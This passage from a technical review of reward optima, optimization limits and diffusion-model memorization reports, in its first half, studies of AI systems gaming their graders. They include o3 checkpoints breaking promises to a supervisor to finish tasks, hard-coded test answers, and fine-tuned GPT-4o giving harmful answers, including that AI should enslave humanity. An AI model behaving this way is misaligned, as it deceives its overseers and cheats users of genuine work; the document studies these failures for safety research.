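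The best direct evidence comes from Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They fine-tuned one copy of each version on invented documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means, and another copy on invented documents describing a grader that rewards honesty. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

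| Point in o3's training | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The effect of the model's beliefs about its grader grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. This does not refute Turner's predictions, because the model was completing its task and did not tamper with any signal. Højmark and colleagues also do not distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that uses approval as a means to something else. The model's written reasoning may not reveal the difference either. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* concludes that "we can't tell what it is" when discussing what o3's reasoning shows about its motives. Still, Christiano expected this trend, and a model like this resembles Turner's trash robot less and less as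 training continues.

### Why gaming is enough for the optimum to matter

A model's motive matters less to users than it does in this debate, because software with hard-coded test answers is useless whether or not the model that wrote it was aiming for reward. If training reliably moves models toward high-scoring behavior that developers don't want, the reward optimum is a useful warning even if no model ever becomes a reward optimizer in Turner's sense.

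The argument about exploration is also much weaker for specification gaming. A model that alters its reward code once in a million attempts will probably never learn to do it. But a model that hard-codes an answer once in a hundred attempts will do so about 1,000 times in a run of 100,000 attempts, and each success makes the next one more likely. The argument depends on how often the model already produces the unwanted behavior, and the human text used to train models describes many ways to cheat.

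Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested how long training a model to behave well protects it against later rewards for bad behavior. They trained an open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, to follow a written set of rules that included avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for breaking the rules. Halfway through training that rewarded harmful answers to certain requests, the models with the earlier training answered 60% of such requests harmfully, compared with 82% for the original model. By the end the rates were about the same, so the earlier training had slowed the approach to the reward optimum but had not prevented it.

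After reinforcement learning that rewarded cheating on programming tasks, the prepared models learned to cheat on similar tasks, but they still cheated less than the original model on short writing tasks unlike those in training. This suggests that the two views apply to different situations. Where developers apply a reward for long enough, its optimum is a good guide to what the model will do, and the path training takes matters more in situations the reward did not cover.

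### When the easier solution is the worse one

If the training path determines how a model behaves in those other situations, developers need gradient descent to favor solutions they would choose. Research on emergent misalignment shows that it sometimes favors solutions they would not choose.

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model learned to write such code, as expected. It also gave harmful answers to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, and sometimes asserted that AI should enslave humanity. The original model never gave such answers. The rate was about 50% when they fine-tuned the newer GPT-4.1.

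A model that wrote insecure code and was otherwise unchanged would also have fit the training examples, so something besides the examples favored the broader change in behavior. The apparent intent behind the code seems to matter. When the users in the training data asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching, training on the same code did not produce similar misbehavior on the standard questions. Betley and colleagues also found the effect in a base model, so safety training cannot be its only cause.

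The leading explanation is that broad misbehavior is easier to learn than narrow misbehavior. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) summarizes work by Soligo and colleagues, who argue that the broad solution is more stable and has a lower loss than the narrow one. If the loss is lower, the objective itself may favor the broad solution, and implicit regularization explains only part of the effect.

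In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning rate schedule while training on risky financial advice, to see whether a different solution would behave better. No run behaved notably better at a similar or lower loss, and in most of their experiments misbehavior grew as training loss fell. They ran this search with only one model and one dataset, so there may be a better-behaved solution that these schedules didn't reach.

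The broad solution may be easy to learn because the model already contains most of it. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) identified internal features that correspond to badly behaved characters, including a "toxic persona" feature that controlled emergent misalignment most strongly. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) searched a million web documents for text related to such features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. On this account, fine-tuning can fit thousands of bad answers by making one existing character more prominent, which takes a smaller change than learning a new rule about code.

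Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested the account on one model with 14 billion parameters. After the first training step, insecure code had already pushed the model slightly further toward broad misbehavior than the same code presented as educational material. Blocking the persona-related part of the model's internal activity throughout a fine-tuning run reduced harmful answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random part of equal size had no effect. But blocking the persona-related part also prevented the model from learning the narrow behavior.

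Other researchers doubt that the model acquires a general bad character. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that misbehavior was strongest on questions that the original model represented as similar to the fine-tuning data. The average correlation between distance from that data and harmfulness was −0.73. Models simply told to be evil showed no such consistent pattern. Reformatting the training examples from advice to code, or the reverse, cut misbehavior by about half on average, even though the content stayed the same. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reports strong effects from superficial properties of the data. Its models' apparent recovery after a few good examples was largely due to differences in response length.

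These findings change how the learned solution is described more than they improve the solution itself. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested a proposed remedy for emergent misalignment, mixing the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. After training on a mixture that was 90% insecure code, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. When the instructions asked for answers as a Python string, as in a coding task, the rate was 25%. With those instructions, the rate was still 22.3% when only 20% of the mixture was insecure code. Training had again produced a solution that fit all the examples, and this one behaved well on the tests developers were most likely to run.

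## The view that training should stop short on purpose

Hubinger wants an objective whose optimum is good, and Turner doubts that training reaches the optimum. A third approach is to limit how hard training optimizes, on the assumption that the objective is flawed and that training could come close to its optimum.

### Why accept a flawed objective?

For a complicated task, nobody knows how to write an objective that stays good however hard a model optimizes it. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) cites a result that, under one strict definition, a reward is safe from exploitation only if it matches the true reward up to scaling. Developers can more realistically find a reward that tracks what they want across ordinary behavior. In a traffic simulator, for example, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes as long as the cars drive roughly as people do.

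Laidlaw and colleagues tested such rewards in simulations of traffic, pandemic control and blood glucose regulation, and on a language model. In every case, unrestricted optimization broke the correlation and left the true reward lower than under the ordinary behavior. Optimizing with a penalty for departing from that behavior raised the true reward. They also proved a lower bound on the improvement. A stronger correlation requires a smaller penalty.

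In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue for stopping short when systems are much more capable. They give conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe by maximizing almost any fixed objective that scores only outcomes. Specifying a safe objective would take an impractical amount of information about what people want. Under the same conditions, random or simple behavior is harmless. For example, if a coding agent at an electricity company acted at random, it would struggle to get a single change accepted and would be even less likely to damage the grid. Marklund and colleagues conclude that limiting capability to the right degree both prevents the catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes.

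### The KL penalty

The most common limit on language models is the KL penalty. The objective is to choose the policy π that maximizes

E_π[r(y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_base)

Here r(y) is the reward for answer y, π_base is the model before reinforcement learning, and the KL term is the average of log(π(y)/π_base(y)) over the new model's answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses β this way, as a measure of optimization pressure. This β is the reciprocal of the β in the knuckle example, which was the penalty strength, so a larger β now means a weaker penalty.

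*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof of the solution:

1. Define π\*(y) = π_base(y) · exp(β · r(y)) / Z, where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.
2. Take logarithms and rearrange, which gives r(y) = (1/β) · [log(π\*(y)/π_base(y)) + log Z].
3. Put this into the objective. The π_base terms cancel and leave (1/β) · [log Z − KL(π ‖ π\*)].

Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The best policy is therefore π\*(y) ∝ π_base(y) · exp(β · r(y)).

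Suppose a model can give a correct answer with reward 1, an evasive answer with reward 0, or nonsense that the reward model mistakenly scores at 3. The base model almost never produces the nonsense.

| β | Correct answer | Evasive answer | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 30% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 94% | 5% | 0.7% |
| 4 | 70% | 0.5% | 30% |
| 6 | 4% | 0.004% | 96% |

Moderate pressure improves this model, although the optimum of the unpenalized reward is pure nonsense. Shapira and colleagues show that the direction of change can reverse as β grows. A kind of answer that scores poorly on average can become rarer at first and then become dominant if a few examples of it score extremely well.

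Developers can also loosen the limit without changing β. Some reset π_base to the current model partway through training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that k rounds of this have the same optimum as one round with a penalty k times weaker, because each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(β · r(y)) again. In its experiments, however, runs with resets achieved a higher true reward than a single run without them. Two procedures with the same optimum produced models of different quality, as one would expect on Turner's view.

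According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit KL penalty often differs little from stopping training once the model has moved a set distance from its base. The penalty yields more reward at the same distance but no more of what developers want.

### Early stopping as a penalty

Early stopping needs no extra term in the loss, but it has much the same effect as a penalty on large weights. Take a model with one weight w and the loss ½h(w − w\*)², where w\* is the best value and h is the curvature. If w starts at zero, each step of gradient descent multiplies the remaining distance to w\* by 1 − ηh, where η is the learning rate. After t steps,

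w = w\* · [1 − (1 − ηh)^t]

Now suppose developers instead add a penalty of ½λw² and train to the minimum. The slope of the total is h(w − w\*) + λw, which is zero at

w = w\* · h/(h + λ)

Both methods leave w between zero and w\*, and furthest from w\* where the curvature is low. There, the first formula is close to w\*hηt and the second to w\*h/λ. These are equal when λ = 1/(ηt), so training for twice as long has about the same effect as halving the penalty.

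With a learning rate of 0.1 and 100 steps, the matching penalty is λ = 0.1. A weight with curvature 0.01 gets 9.5% of the way to its best value under early stopping and 9.1% under the penalty. The match is looser for a weight with curvature 1, which gets nearly 100% of the way under early stopping and 91% under the penalty.

Low curvature often corresponds to details that matter for only a few examples. In the earlier cat-and-dog model, the weight w affects all 100 photographs, while each photograph's own weight affects only that photograph. If the loss is half the squared error averaged over the photographs, the curvature is 1 for w and 0.01 for each individual weight. With a learning rate of 0.1, w reaches 0.79 within 50 steps. At step 100 the model still outputs +0.63 for a mislabeled cat and so classifies the photograph as a cat. It starts to reproduce the wrong labels only after about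 590 steps.

In the earlier variant where all ten wrong labels belong to one breed, the curvature for that breed's input is 0.1, and the model learns the errors about ten times as fast.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a limit with a more direct guarantee. Her quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution over actions, such as the actions a person might take. It ranks them by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q of the probability, and picks at random from that fraction. At q = 1 it imitates the trusted distribution, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer.

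The guarantee follows from the definition. Quantilizing makes an action at most 1/q times as likely as before, so P(a) ≤ π_base(a)/q for every action a. Let c(a) be the harm that an action does, which is zero or more. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding over all actions gives

expected harm under P ≤ (1/q) · expected harm under π_base

If the trusted distribution causes a disaster once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes one at most once in ten thousand. This bound holds even if developers don't know which actions are harmful and the utility function leaves out the harm. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) adds that no other strategy with the same bound on harm has higher expected utility.

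Some common methods have similar guarantees. If developers draw N answers from a model and keep the one with the highest reward, no answer becomes more than N times as likely. With a KL penalty, if the reward always lies between 0 and 1, no answer becomes more than e^β times as likely, because Z is at least 1. At β = 4.6 that factor is about 100, the same as for q = 0.01.

The guarantee is much weaker for repeated decisions. If harm depends on a combination of three actions, and the agent quantilizes each one separately at q = 0.01, the bound on the combination is a factor of a million, which would allow a one-in-a-million disaster to become certain. Quantilizing the whole plan once would keep the factor at 100, but the agent would have to search over complete plans.

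Taylor's bound also concerns only harm. Carey (2019), in *When to use quantilization*, considers actions with effects that the utility function leaves out. A quantilizer gives the best guarantee if those effects can be arbitrarily bad but never good. But if they can also be arbitrarily good, only exact imitation gives any guarantee, because a quantilizer might preserve the hidden harms of ordinary actions and lose the hidden benefits that offset them.

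### What a limit costs

A limit on optimization suppresses unexpectedly good actions as well as unexpectedly bad ones. If an action has a probability of one in a billion under the trusted distribution, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 takes it with a probability of at most one in ten million, whether it would cause a disaster or cure cancer.

Developers who want new abilities therefore have a reason to remove the limit. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source system for training reasoning models, drops the KL penalty because training can move these models far from where they started. It also replaces the reward model with a rule that checks the final answer, which removes one of the main reasons for the penalty.

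A weak penalty can have little effect on performance. On mathematics problems, *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) found little difference in performance with and without one. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training easily collapsed without a penalty and that a strength of only 0.0001 fixed this. But that strength corresponds to β = 10,000, so a reward advantage of 0.01 multiplies an answer's odds by e^100. Such a penalty may keep training stable while barely protecting against a flawed reward at the optimum.

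Defenders of strong limits reply that not all of the lost reward reflects lost ability. In the table above, nearly all the extra reward between β = 2 and β = 6 comes from nonsense. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' result, developers can relax the limit where the reward is more accurate. This reply is a good answer for tasks where modest improvement on human work is enough, but it doesn't help developers who need a strategy that no human would try. It also assumes that developers can find the right limit, which is difficult if they cannot measure the true reward.

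### When the trusted distribution is flawed

The safety of every limit of this kind depends on the starting distribution. If a model hard-codes test answers once in a hundred attempts and those attempts score best, quantilizing at q = 0.01 makes it hard-code them every time. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) makes the same point about the KL penalty, which limits how far a model moves but not in which direction. The penalty guarantees that cheating stays rare only if the starting model rarely cheats and the permitted distance is small.

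Even a distribution learned from trustworthy people may be unsafe. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) points out that a base model only predicts what people would do. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful predictor cannot rule out simple behavior that those people would never choose, so it assigns that behavior a small probability, which reinforcement learning can amplify.

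Cohen and colleagues tested this with Mixtral, an open-weight base model. One copy played a student, and a reinforcement learning agent played a teacher that was rewarded when the student's replies sounded positive. The agent's KL divergence from Mixtral was capped at 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, and each empty reply received a neutral score of 0.5. The switch to silence used most of the 20 nats, because Mixtral itself then predicted that the silence would continue. GPT-3.5, used as a judge, rated the original model above the 10-nat agent in 85% of comparisons and above the 20-nat agent in 89%.

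With an allowance of 10 nats, training can turn something the base model does once in about 22,000 conversations into something the trained model always does. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers fall silent even that often, so the trained model stayed within the limit relative to the base model but probably exceeded it relative to the people the base model imitated.

They propose a more pessimistic imitator as a remedy. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the trusted people would give it, and assigns the remaining probability to asking a person for help. With high probability, a KL limit relative to this imitator is at least as strict as one relative to the trusted people. But nobody yet knows how to build a practical version, and Cohen and colleagues accept that it might achieve only "decently-superhuman performance."

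### When the reward has a heavy tail

The KL penalty can fail even with a good base model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the reward as true utility plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. If errors make the reward heavy-tailed, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no KL divergence from the base model. When true utility is light-tailed, that policy is no more useful than the base model.

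The proof raises the total probability of answers that score above a threshold t to c/t, where c is a constant. This adds at least about c to the average reward, because each of those answers scores more than t. The table shows the KL divergence from the base model for c = 10, first when the base model's answers score above t with probability 1/t³ and then when that probability is e^(−t).

| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | KL cost, heavy tail (1/t³) | KL cost, light tail (e^(−t)) |
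|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

With the heavy tail, the model can behave normally 99.999% of the time and still collect the extra reward while incurring almost no penalty. The formula for the optimal policy also no longer applies, because Z is infinite and the penalized objective has no maximum.

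Kwa and colleagues found little sign of this in two open reward models, whose scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences that would score unusually well. Using the best of these 1% of the time would have added about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by only about 0.02.

Kwa and colleagues proved that weakening the KL penalty can raise true utility without limit when errors are light-tailed and independent of that utility. Independence is doubtful in practice, since quality often falls in measured runs after too much optimization. They therefore conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why training on human feedback has worked as well as it has.

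Defenders can change the penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues prefer chi-squared divergence, which grows with the probability ratio instead of its logarithm. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses Rényi divergence, a family of measures that approaches KL at order 1. In the heavy-tailed example, the order-2 version rises from 9.2 at t = 100 to 18.4 at t = 1,000,000, so the penalty grows as the trick becomes more extreme. At infinite order, the measure depends only on the largest factor by which any answer's probability increases, and a quantilizer caps that factor at 1/q.

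Developers can also cap the reward, which removes the heavy tail. But sometimes they care about the outcomes in that tail. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent. If its reward counted an enormous loss the same as a moderate one, the agent would have no more reason to avoid the enormous loss than the moderate one.

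## Does longer training make image generators copy their data?

The image generator with the lowest possible training loss can produce only copies of its training images, so a generator can make new images only if something keeps it from reaching that optimum. Unlike penalties and quantilizers, this limit need not be deliberate. Image generation is the clearest case of an unwanted optimum, because researchers can write the optimum down exactly and measure how close a network comes to it. Networks trained for long enough on a small collection do start to copy, but on a large collection, training normally ends before copying starts.

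### Why the lowest loss means copying

Most image generators are diffusion models. During training, a program adds random noise to an image and the network predicts the clean original. The loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the original, averaged over the training images and over noise levels from faint to strong enough to hide the image. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise, moves part of the way toward the network's prediction, and repeats this at lower and lower noise levels until no noise remains.

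Let y₁ to yₙ be the training images and let x = yᵢ + σz be a noisy one, where z is random noise from a bell curve and σ is the noise level. The best possible guess follows in three steps:

1. Any of the training images could have produced x. The guess with the lowest average squared error is the mean of these candidates, weighted by how probable each one is given x.
2. The program picks every image equally often, and small amounts of noise are more probable than large ones. The weight of yᵢ is therefore proportional to exp(−‖x − yᵢ‖²/2σ²), which is larger the closer x is to yᵢ.
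3. The best guess is D(x) = Σ yᵢ exp(−‖x − yᵢ‖²/2σ²) / Σ exp(−‖x − yᵢ‖²/2σ²).

Kaiser and Kollmann (2026), in *Beyond Sample Copying*, describe the two extremes of this formula. When the noise is very strong, all the weights are nearly equal and the best guess is the average of the whole training set. As the noise approaches zero, all the weight moves to the nearest training image, so generation ends on that image.

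Suppose the training set consists of just two numbers, −1 and +1, each standing for an image. Their weights are exp(−(x + 1)²/2σ²) and exp(−(x − 1)²/2σ²). Multiplying out the squares and canceling the common factor leaves e^(−x/σ²) and e^(x/σ²), so

D(x) = (e^(x/σ²) − e^(−x/σ²)) / (e^(x/σ²) + e^(−x/σ²)) = tanh(x/σ²)

At σ = 2 and x = 0.2, this denoiser returns about 0.05, close to the average of the data. At σ = 0.3, it returns about 0.98 for the same x, almost exactly the training point +1.

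Suppose the two numbers came from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The best denoiser for that whole distribution, called the population optimum, is x/(1 + σ²). At σ = 2 it returns 0.04, close to the copying denoiser's output, but at σ = 0.3 it returns 0.18. The table shows one sample from each denoiser as the noise falls. Each step moves x to D(x) + (new σ/old σ) · (x − D(x)).

| Noise level σ | Sample using tanh(x/σ²) | Sample using x/(1 + σ²) |
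|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

The copying denoiser ends on a training point, while the population optimum produces a new number. With finer steps, the copying denoiser would take every positive start to +1 and every negative start to −1. At σ = 0.3, its loss on the two training points is about 0.001, compared with 0.083 for the population optimum, so training pushes the model toward copying. On new numbers from the bell curve, the copying denoiser does worse, with a loss of about 0.41 compared with 0.083 for the population optimum.

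Some error in the denoiser prevents the collapse. Kaiser and Kollmann model an imperfect network as the best denoiser for a blurred version of the data, with each training point spread over a distance δ. With δ = 0.5, the guess for x = 0.2 at σ = 0.3 falls from 0.98 to 0.29, and the finished samples scatter around −1 and +1 instead of landing exactly on them.

A model at the training objective's optimum reproduces its training images unless their number grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, according to *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues, 2025). Even a 32-by-32 grayscale picture has 1,024 dimensions, so collecting more images does not prevent this copying at any realistic scale.

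### How long copying takes to start

Training on more images delays copying, and Bonnaire and colleagues measured by how much. They trained U-Nets, a standard type of image network, on sets of 128 to 32,768 celebrity faces, shrunk to 32-by-32 grayscale. They counted a generated face as a copy if its distance to the nearest training face was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

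In a network with 4 million parameters, image quality stopped improving after about 100,000 training steps, however many faces were in the training set. Copying began after about 300 steps per training image. Together, these two numbers imply the following:

| Training images | Good images from about | Copies from about |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 100,000 steps | 38,000 steps |
| 1,024 | 100,000 steps | 307,000 steps |
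| 8,192 | 100,000 steps | 2.5 million steps |
| 32,768 | 100,000 steps | 9.8 million steps |

With 128 images, the network never makes good pictures without copying. A training period when it does first appears at roughly 330 images, and its length grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. The figure in the last row may be too pessimistic, because with 32,768 faces the training and test losses were still close together after 11 million steps. A network of this size may have little capacity to memorize so many faces.

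Bonnaire and colleagues also varied the width of the network, from 1 million to 16 million parameters. Doubling the width roughly halved both the training time needed to generate good images and the time before copying began. The number of training images needed to separate these two times therefore stayed about the same, but a developer who widens the network without reducing the number of training steps brings the model closer to copying.

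The same pattern holds in much larger networks. Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, trained models with about half a billion parameters on 2,048 to 16,384 small color photographs from the standard CIFAR-10 collection. After 262,144 steps, 1% of the images from the model with the largest training set were copies, and the share reached 100% with the smaller sets. When they stopped training on the largest set as copying was about to begin, none of the generated images were copies. The model's FID, a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images, was then 5.4, its lowest value in the run. They found the same proportional delay in diffusion models that write text and in fine-tuning Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator.

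A further experiment shows that the network generalizes before it starts to copy. Favero and colleagues trained two models on non-overlapping sets of 2,048 faces and gave both the same starting noise. Early in training, the two models generated nearly identical faces. Once copying began, their outputs diverged as each model's faces became more like those in its own training set.

But stopping early cannot make up for too little data. Favero and colleagues also trained models on strings from an artificial language whose rules they knew, so they could check every output. In one version of the language, a model needed about 4,096 examples to learn all the rules. With 16,384 examples, the model wrote valid new strings before it copied any, but with 256, its strings became valid only when they were copies. If a dataset is small, stopping before copying begins may therefore produce only mediocre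 models.

### Why single images take so long to learn

The loss is an average over n training images, so a change that improves the guess only near one image affects about 1/n of the loss. Its gradient is therefore small, and the model takes about n times as long to learn it. The cat-and-dog model was slow to learn its weights for individual photographs for the same reason. Broad patterns, such as the position of the eyes in a face, affect most of the images at once, so the model doesn't learn them more slowly when images are added.

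Favero and colleagues proved a version of this for kernel methods, which are simplified models of neural networks whose training has an exact solution. In these models, the time needed to fit the details around individual images grows at least in proportion to n, and it is longer at lower noise levels, where copying happens.

In *First Learn, Then Memorize*, Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026) trace the delay to the way diffusion training shows the network each image many times with different noise. This makes the network learn broad patterns quickly and details tied to the noise around single images slowly. They then added a penalty aimed only at learning these details, and it suppressed copying in U-Nets. This is good evidence that learning these details causes copying. It also means that developers could change the objective instead of relying on when training stops.

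Researchers disagree about whether to measure the delay before copying in training steps or in images processed. Bonnaire and colleagues found that how often the network revisits each image does not by itself determine when copying begins. When they used every image in every step, so that all their models had seen each image equally often, larger datasets still postponed copying in proportion to their size. Favero and colleagues likewise found that copying began after about the same number of steps whether each step used a few images or all of them. Marion and Wu, however, varied the number of images per step from 16 to 128 and found that doubling it halved the number of steps before copying began. A developer who doubles the number of images per step could therefore keep the same limit on steps according to Favero and colleagues, but would have to halve it according to Marion and Wu.

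### How much of this is settled?

Marion and Wu think it is largely settled why large image generators do not copy their training data. In their view, a model starts copying only after a training time proportional to the size of its dataset, and developers stop training long before that. They think researchers should now study what a network learns before it starts to copy.

Their own experiments used up to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images and networks with 3 million to 201 million parameters. More data delayed copying, slowed its spread once it had begun, and improved the best images. Larger networks also improved the best images but copied sooner. These results support their account at moderate scale. Whether it extends to large commercial systems is a conjecture, because a run long enough to test it would be impractical.

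In their experiments, the distance between generated and real images fell, rose and fell again, a pattern called double descent. They had expected it to fall until copying began and then rise. The double descent appeared whether they compared the generated images with training images or test images, so ordinary overfitting cannot explain it. They also checked whether the network was learning to handle different noise levels at different times, but found no meaningful pattern. The results of Bonnaire and colleagues contain a similar rise and fall, though Marion and Wu did not see one in similar experiments on ImageNet, a larger and more varied collection. A network can therefore have a low training loss and still generate poor images for a while without copying.

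Marion and Wu also found that the usual measures of image quality do not detect copying. Copied training images resemble test images about as closely as new images do, because the training and test images come from the same source. A developer who tracks only quality could miss when copying begins.

### Capacity, learning rate and architecture

Other researchers attribute the absence of copying to network size, learning rate or architecture. These explanations are compatible with slow learning, but some would apply to longer runs better than others.

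A network may be too small to store its dataset. In *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2025) tested this on artificial data from a known source. They compared the training loss of an ideal denoiser for the source with that of a denoiser that memorizes as many examples as a network of a given size can hold. They predicted that a trained network would copy when the memorizing denoiser had the lower loss, which very accurately predicted the network size at which copying took over. *Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that removing some of a trained network's parameters reduced copying and preserved image quality.

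In the results of Bonnaire and Favero, networks first made new images and then began to copy with no change in size, so limited capacity cannot explain why they didn't copy from the start. Limited capacity would still prevent some networks from ever copying, because above a certain number of training images, which depends on the network, the copying denoiser is too complicated for the network to represent.

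**Learning rate.** The copying denoiser usually sits in a sharply curved minimum, so gradient descent with a large enough learning rate should overshoot it, as in the earlier example with two minima. Marion and Wu found that higher learning rates delayed copying, even after adjusting for the larger steps, and improved the images. But the improvement appeared partway through training, and the theory describes only where training ends.

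Many image networks apply the same operations to every small region of a picture. Some researchers argue that this favors new combinations of familiar parts over exact copies of whole images. Marion and Wu used only one type of network, so they did not test this explanation.

Limited network capacity helps prevent copying however long training continues, but less so when developers build a larger network. Slow learning helps only until the run is long enough. A high learning rate also helps, but developers might lower it to reduce the loss further, which would weaken the protection.

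### When a model overfits but does not copy

It may seem that a diffusion model must start copying once it has fitted its training loss almost perfectly. A theory from August 2026 shows that the two can be far apart. Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models*, analyze kernel methods in the case where the number of training images n is comparable to the number of dimensions d. They find three phases:

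| Training time | Training loss | Guesses on new images | What the model generates |
|---|---|---|---|
| About d | Falling | At their best | New samples with the broad statistics of the data |
| Higher powers of d | Close to zero | As if the input were all noise | Neither the source distribution nor the training images |
| Longer than any power of d | Lowest possible | Twice the error of the middle phase | Copies |

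In the middle phase, the model lowers its training loss by adding a narrow correction around each training image. Away from those images, it loses the statistics it had learned. The corrections barely affect generation, because in a high-dimensional space a path that starts from random noise almost never comes close enough to a training image to reach its correction. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues prove this for the beginning of the middle phase.

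The model copies its training data only when the corrections spread and it approaches the exact optimum. Given a noisy new image, a model at the optimum returns the nearest training image, which in this setting is almost unrelated to the right answer. This roughly doubles the total error.

The theory describes models much simpler than real image generators. It uses a separate model for each noise level, and these models can generate only samples from a multidimensional bell curve, which no realistic set of photographs follows, so its timescales should not be taken as forecasts. In the experiments by Bonnaire and colleagues, test loss began to rise before copying started, but copying followed within the same run.

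Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues cite a study of real image generators as evidence that a model can overfit its objective and still generate new images. In that study, Kaiser and Kollmann examined EDM and EDM2, two families of high-quality image models, on CIFAR and ImageNet pictures. With enough training, the error on held-out pictures started to rise at medium noise levels while the error on training pictures kept falling. The gap between the two errors grew with longer training, larger models and smaller datasets.

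A diffusion model's samples can become unusually similar to its training data while the test loss is still falling. Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026) found this in *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models* by training the same network on two separate datasets and measuring how close its samples came to each. They attribute it to the network learning coarse features first, which depend little on the particular training images, and then finer features, which depend on them more and more. Stopping at the lowest test loss may therefore be too late where privacy matters, for example with medical images, even if no output counts as a copy under the usual definition.

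A rising test loss is therefore an imperfect warning of copying. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) proposes comparing how sharply the loss curves around training images and validation images, and stopping training when the difference passes a threshold. In its experiments, curvature around the training images began to rise before any copying, while curvature around the validation images marked the onset of copying. The method does not require generating thousands of images at every check, but developers still have to choose the threshold.

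### Where a large dataset gives less protection

Large image generators sometimes reproduce training images. Bonnaire and colleagues cite earlier studies that found copies in the outputs of Stable Diffusion and DALL·E, both trained on very large collections. Some images may be copied much earlier in training than others, which an average time to copying would not show. *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that models often reproduce only part of their training data, so the same model can generate both copies and new images.

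Typical images seem to be most at risk of being copied. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) found that models copied common kinds of examples sooner than rare ones, even though no example appeared twice in the training data. Repeated images should be at still greater risk. A picture that appears 100 times has 100 times the usual weight in the loss, and the 1/n argument implies that a network would learn its details about 100 times sooner.

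A detailed prompt can also reduce the effective size of the dataset. Kaiser and Kollmann point out that when a generator receives a label or description, the best denoiser averages only over the training images that match it. If just one image in a billion has a given caption, the best denoiser given that caption always outputs that image. They therefore expect the gap between training and validation error to grow as labels become more specific.

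Fine-tuning more directly reduces the amount of data a model trains on. Favero and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on only 8,192 images, and it began copying them during the run, even though its original training set was vastly larger. Someone who adapts a large generator to a few hundred pictures by one artist may have almost no time to train it before it starts copying them.

For image generators, good behavior depends on training that falls short of the optimum. Fitting the same images more closely eventually makes the model worse, and no feasible number of images makes the exact optimum safe. But developers can delay copying by using more images, which lets the model train for longer before it begins. On the figures from Bonnaire and colleagues, a developer who doubles the width of the network and trains for the same number of steps needs twice as many images to keep the same margin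 before copying starts.

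## Why do language models recite some of their training text?

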